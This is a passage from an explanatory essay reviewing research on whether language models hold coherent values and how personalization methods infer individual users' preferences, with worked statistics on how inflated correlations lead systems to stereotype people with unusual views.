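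However, it is doubtful that these are the models' own values. Ye and colleagues ran each model with 21 prompts, each anchoring it to particular values, and treated each pairing of model and prompt as a separate subject, for 693 in total. Much of the variation among the subjects must come from the prompts, so the five factors may mostly describe how models play characters with different values. Some of the structure could also have come from the models used to identify and score the values.

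### Where the two sides disagree

Some of the disagreement is about old models. Ceron and colleagues tested models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now out of date, and even among these the larger models were more stable. Later studies support this trend, so unstable answers to reworded questions are a weaker argument against coherence than they were in 2024. The finding that models hold an uneven mix of positions across policy areas has held up better, since it also appears in the newer models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested.

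Much of the rest depends on whether models have to choose a side. Aldahoul and colleagues took political questions from real ChatGPT conversations and put them to five other models. Three judge models classified the free-text answers by majority vote, and 64% to 80% were neutral, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were 80% neutral, 18% liberal and 3% conservative. The judges agreed only modestly, but a survey that allows only "support" or "oppose" clearly draws out positions that models often don't express in conversation. Moore and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones.

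Single answers also differ from averages. Some models often choose option A regardless of its content. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the options, which turns this tendency into a 50–50 preference. They interpret the tendency as a way of expressing indifference, and their utilities fit better after averaging. But the model's single answers still depend on which option came first.

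Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that a model's individual answers can vary between runs even though overall value profiles are similar across models. When GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to choose emojis for tweets, more than half of the questions got different answers across five identical runs. Yet when the researchers put 150,000 value-related queries to each of 106 models, the models' profiles formed a tight cluster. Most models' profiles were further from that of every country in the World Values Survey than any two countries' profiles were from each other.

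A stable average doesn't show that a model has settled values, because averaging 150,000 answers would remove almost any amount of randomness. Zhang and colleagues also found that about half of the 21 models they examined in detail varied less than the people of any country, but we would expect that of any single respondent. The average is useful for judging how a model will influence millions of conversations, but someone who asks for advice once gets a single answer, which may depend on the wording or on chance.

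## What does this mean for learning people's values?

A system that learns someone's values from a few answers has to infer the rest from the links it assumes between values. If those links are too strong, the system will stereotype people and be too confident in its guesses to check them.

### One answer, two guesses

Suppose attitudes to climate policy and veterans' care both follow a bell curve, and someone is 1.5 standard deviations above average on climate policy. The table uses the earlier formulas to calculate the average and spread of attitudes to veterans' care among people with that climate score.

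| | True correlation of 0.2 | Assumed correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess for veterans' care | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Spread around the guess | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Share of such people below average | 38% | 13% |

Suppose the system asks a question whenever it has less than 80% confidence about which side of the average a person is on. With the true correlation, its confidence is 62%, so it asks. With the inflated one, its confidence is 87%, so it doesn't ask, and it gets 38 out of 100 such people wrong. Tripling a correlation is within the range that Bang and colleagues measured in simulated publics.

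Asking about other subjects helps less than one might expect. If every pair of attitudes has a correlation of *r*, then after *k* answers

share of variance left in an unasked attitude = 1 − *kr*² / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the answers to different questions correlate at 0.2, ten answers leave 86% of the variance in the answer to another question unexplained, and no number of answers can bring that below 80%. At a correlation of 0.6, three answers leave only 51% unexplained. So when people's attitudes are loosely linked, a system can learn most of what someone thinks about a subject only by asking about that subject.

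### One reward model for everyone

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. It gives each reply a score, and

chance of preferring reply A to reply B = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Everyone shares the same scores, so the model ignores the links between one person's preferences and treats disagreement as noise.

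This works fairly well where people want the same things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models with no information about the user picked that user's preferred reply 70–75% of the time, partly because most people like clear structure and practical advice. Accuracy was 98–99% when the user's own criteria were available.

### Placing people on shared dimensions

*LoRe* (2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) give each person a separate score made from shared parts:

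score for a person = *w*₁ × (score on dimension 1) + *w*₂ × (score on dimension 2) + …

One dimension might be conciseness and another formality. The system learns the dimensions from everybody's choices, and can then estimate a new user's weights, *w*, from only a few of their choices.

The method needs fewer questions because it assumes that people's preferences are correlated in a particular way. In a model with two dimensions, two numbers determine all of a person's preferences. If people who like concise replies usually like informal ones too, a single dimension may cover both, in which case the model can't represent someone who wants concise, formal replies.

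Dropping minor dimensions can also erase a minority's preferences. Suppose 95% of people differ along one dimension with a variance of 1, and the other 5% differ along an unrelated one with a variance of 4. The second dimension accounts for all the variation among the 5%, but only 17% of the total variation (0.20 out of 1.15). *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves a version of this for recommender systems. When the two groups' preferences are unrelated and the system drops the weaker dimensions, every majority user gets their favourite item, and minority users get popular items they don't like.

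Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether the personal weights help. They split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on Community Alignment, a large set of people's choices between chatbot replies. The personal part didn't reliably help on a second dataset, PRISM, either. Fitting it to a new user's first five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

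They also found an error in the code released with *LoRe*. The code formatted the preferred reply as ordinary text and the rejected one as a bracketed list, so a model could tell them apart by punctuation. Correcting this lowered the method's accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the standard reward model it builds on.

The null result doesn't prove that people's preferences are all alike. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, their method detected the difference, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But the method could still have missed preferences that are weaker or that the model represents differently.

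Surveys about values give a more encouraging result. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) inferred a profile of 32 numbers for each of 848 Americans and Britons from about 130 of their World Values Survey answers. The profiles correctly predicted 78.9% of their other answers, compared with 75.9% for a version of *LoRe* and about 73% for always choosing the most common answer. Known answers may help more here because both they and the answers to be predicted are about values, while a choice between two chatbot replies can depend on length, tone or chance.

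Getting a language model to use the profile was harder. When Xu and colleagues used it to steer Llama 3 8B, accuracy was 64.9%, worse than always giving the most common answer and only 1.6 points better than steering with an average profile.

### People whose views cross the usual lines

Overall accuracy can hide very poor results for people with unusual preferences. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) adapted two datasets so that 15% of users had rare preferences, then measured how often reward models picked the reply each user preferred. Guessing at random would be right half the time.

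| Method | Minority, first dataset | Majority, first dataset | Minority, second dataset | Majority, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 57% | 88% | 31% | 79% |
| VPL (infers a profile of each user) | 50% | 87% | 31% | 77% |
| GPO (learns from a few examples per user) | 34% | 89% | 34% | 78% |
| P-RLHF (learns a code for each user) | 70% | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| PAFO | 75% | 91% | 74% | 79% |

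Figures well below 50% mean that the model was giving minority users the majority's preferences. Two of the three personalised methods did this on the second dataset, scoring about as badly as the single reward model. Zhao and colleagues blame the training data, which contains more examples of common preferences, and more consistent ones.

Their own method, PAFO, first trains a model on everyone and then trains a specialist copy of it on each minority group. A final model learns to reproduce each specialist's judgements on that specialist's group, and it doesn't need a label for a new user's group. The specialists alone would be a poor solution because, on the second dataset, one trained further on minority users was right 83% of the time for them but only 49% for the majority.

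Because the researchers constructed these groups, we can't tell from the gaps how badly real users fare. *P-GenRM* (2026), which sorts PRISM users into types, reports almost no gap, with 65.2% accuracy when types are weighted equally and 65.3% when choices are. But the method created these types itself, and they may not isolate the people it serves worst.

In Xu and colleagues' survey test, 27% of answers differed from the most common one. The steered model got 40.7% of these right, 6.4 points more than with an average profile, and its accuracy on the other answers barely fell. On a second survey, it gained 11.2 points on minority answers but lost 3.7 on majority ones. A score below 50% on minority answers isn't necessarily a fault. If people with a certain profile have a 40% chance of holding the minority view, the best single guess is still the majority view, and the harm comes from acting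 on that guess as if it were certain.

Language models have a similar weakness when they play characters. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) found that models of the time were 9.7% less steerable towards personas whose stance was unusual for their group, and the gap was largest for political personas.

### Written value profiles

A value profile can also be a short text. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had one language model read some of a person's ratings and describe the values behind them. They trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from that description alone. The description can record unusual combinations of views, such as being economically conservative but populist on trade.

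On four large datasets, the descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the original ratings, measured by how much each improved the second model's predictions. They were also more informative than demographics on every dataset that had both, except a survey of American political opinion, where people's stated politics predicted a lot.

On that survey, sorting everyone into two profiles kept 51% of the useful information. One group was mostly liberal and the other almost entirely conservative. Eight profiles did about as well as giving each person their own. A developer could therefore get good average results from a few political types and still misrepresent anyone who doesn't fit them.

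The same answers can also come from different values. Someone might oppose a petrol tax because they distrust the government or because they worry about poor drivers, and these reasons suggest different views on veterans' care. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may pick one explanation arbitrarily, but because the description is text, the person can read and correct it.

Adding a person's values to a demographic profile doesn't guarantee that a model's answers will be more individual. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's answers for a person were closer to the typical answers of their demographic group than the person's real answers were. Answers from another randomly chosen member of the group would be closer about half the time. GPT-5.1's answers were closer 81% of the time when it was given a demographic profile,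 and 93% of the time when it was also given statements about the person's values.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because a good guess from limited information should be closer to the average than most people's real answers are. Replacing the profile with a conversation lowered GPT-5.1's figure to 32%, but its answers also matched people's real ones less well, so some of the extra variety may have been error.

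### When simulated answers replace human feedback

Human feedback is expensive, so developers often generate it with language models instead. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) describes a typical procedure. One model writes a user's opening message as a random persona, and the conversation ends with two candidate replies. A second model then votes 32 times on which reply is better. The paper warns that such a model's votes can be consistent without matching people's preferences.

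The personas may add less variety than they seem to. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) tested simulated feedback on designs and found that detailed personas had preferences very similar to those of personas with no features.

Excess correlation does little harm by itself when the data is used to train one reward model for everyone, since that model only needs the average preference in each comparison. It does more harm to a system that infers one preference from another. If the system is trained on a simulated public with a correlation of 0.6, it will learn 0.6, and more simulated data will make that estimate more precise but no more accurate. Testing on simulated people won't reveal the error either. In the opening example, the system would be right about 87% of simulated people and 62% of real ones.

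A sample of 200 people who answer both questions would be enough to detect this. If the true correlation were 0.2, the estimate would usually fall between about 0.07 and 0.33, far enough below 0.6 to rule it out.

Shi and Haupt found too little disagreement among simulated philosophers and conclude that current models may be unsuitable for learning people's values where the diversity of views matters. They also point out that the real philosophers disagreed widely on questions relevant to AI alignment, so feedback from simulated experts could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.

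### Should a model reproduce human correlations?

Williams and colleagues argue that a model represents a population only if it reproduces the correlations between people's answers. In the three imaginary publics at the start, each policy was equally popular, but the number who supported both was 25, 35 or 50. Someone looking for a popular compromise with a simulated public that gets these correlations wrong could badly misjudge how many people would accept the whole package.

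The opposing argument is that many of these correlations are accidents of party and history. Economic and social views correlate in the United States, hardly at all in the typical country, and slightly in the opposite direction in Hungary. A correlation across people can even have the opposite sign from the correlation within one person over time. An American who wants higher taxes on the rich hasn't stated a view on abortion. Sorensen and colleagues also favor focusing on the individual because it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse on reflection than by groups they didn't choose to join.

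Much of this disagreement disappears once the purpose is clear. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) similarly says that matching public opinion is desirable in some applications and not in others.

A model meant to represent a public should reproduce the correlations between people's views, whatever caused them. A simulated American public whose views didn't cluster by party would be inaccurate, even if we think the country would be better off without that clustering. For testing whether a product copes with unusual users, *Persona Generators* (Paglieri and Cross, 2026) recommends covering the full range of possible people instead of matching how common each type is.

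When a system serves one person, correlations between values are evidence about what that person probably thinks, but they don't settle what the person wants. A system that ignores them also makes an assumption, because it treats everyone as average on whatever it hasn't asked about. It is harder to decide whether a system should act on a guess at all. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) objects that simulations of people usually assume settled views, when preferences may be malleable. If so, a system that shows people only what it expects them to like could create the preferences it predicted. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that personalised answers systematically left out useful options.

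Developers choosing a model's own values need arguments for the values themselves. A correlation between two opinions among voters is no reason for a model to hold both, and to copy voters, developers would first have to decide which country's to use. Human correlations are still useful as a warning, because a model trained towards one value may pick up others that usually accompany it.

### What a careful system would do

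First, a system must keep a range of possibilities for each person instead of a single profile. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier shared-dimension methods for giving each user a single point with no measure of uncertainty. The system's confidence must also match its accuracy, so that when it is 70% sure, it is right about 70% of the time, including for people with unusual combinations of views.

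The system can then choose questions by how much the answers would tell it. Suppose it measures uncertainty by adding up the variance of all the attitudes it cares about. If each has a variance of 1, the answer to a perfectly reliable question removes

1 + the sum of its squared correlations with the other attitudes

Asking a question that correlates at 0.5 with ten others removes 3.5 units of variance, while asking one that correlates at 0.1 with them removes 1.1. Inflated correlations make every question look more informative than it is, so the system stops asking too early.

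Xu and colleagues' system similarly picks the question that should most improve its predictions of other answers. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to help only a small fraction as much as the first. On the World Values Survey, it asked an average of 8 out of 131 questions and got about 94% of the improvement available from a person's full set of answers. A standard adaptive test, which places everyone on a single scale, got at most 42% with its own stopping rule, but the two performed about equally on the second survey. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, also learned the links between preferences from complete profiles before questioning new users. Their system matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for one trained by reinforcement learning, and needed far fewer questions.

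A few well-chosen questions will work best for people whose answers follow common patterns. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring how well someone's answers fit the patterns in the population and asking more questions when they fit badly.

Finally, what a person says about a subject should count for more than anything the system inferred, and overly strong links get in the way of this too. Suppose the person in the opening example answers a question about veterans' care one standard deviation below average, and the question has a reliability of 0.7. Combining that answer with the inference in the statistically correct way gives an estimate of −0.60 if the system assumes a correlation of 0.2, but −0.24 if it assumes 0.6. The second system discounts most of the answer because it didn't fit the type. If an answer is surprising, the system can ask again in different words, and if the person repeats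 it, the system should drop its guess.
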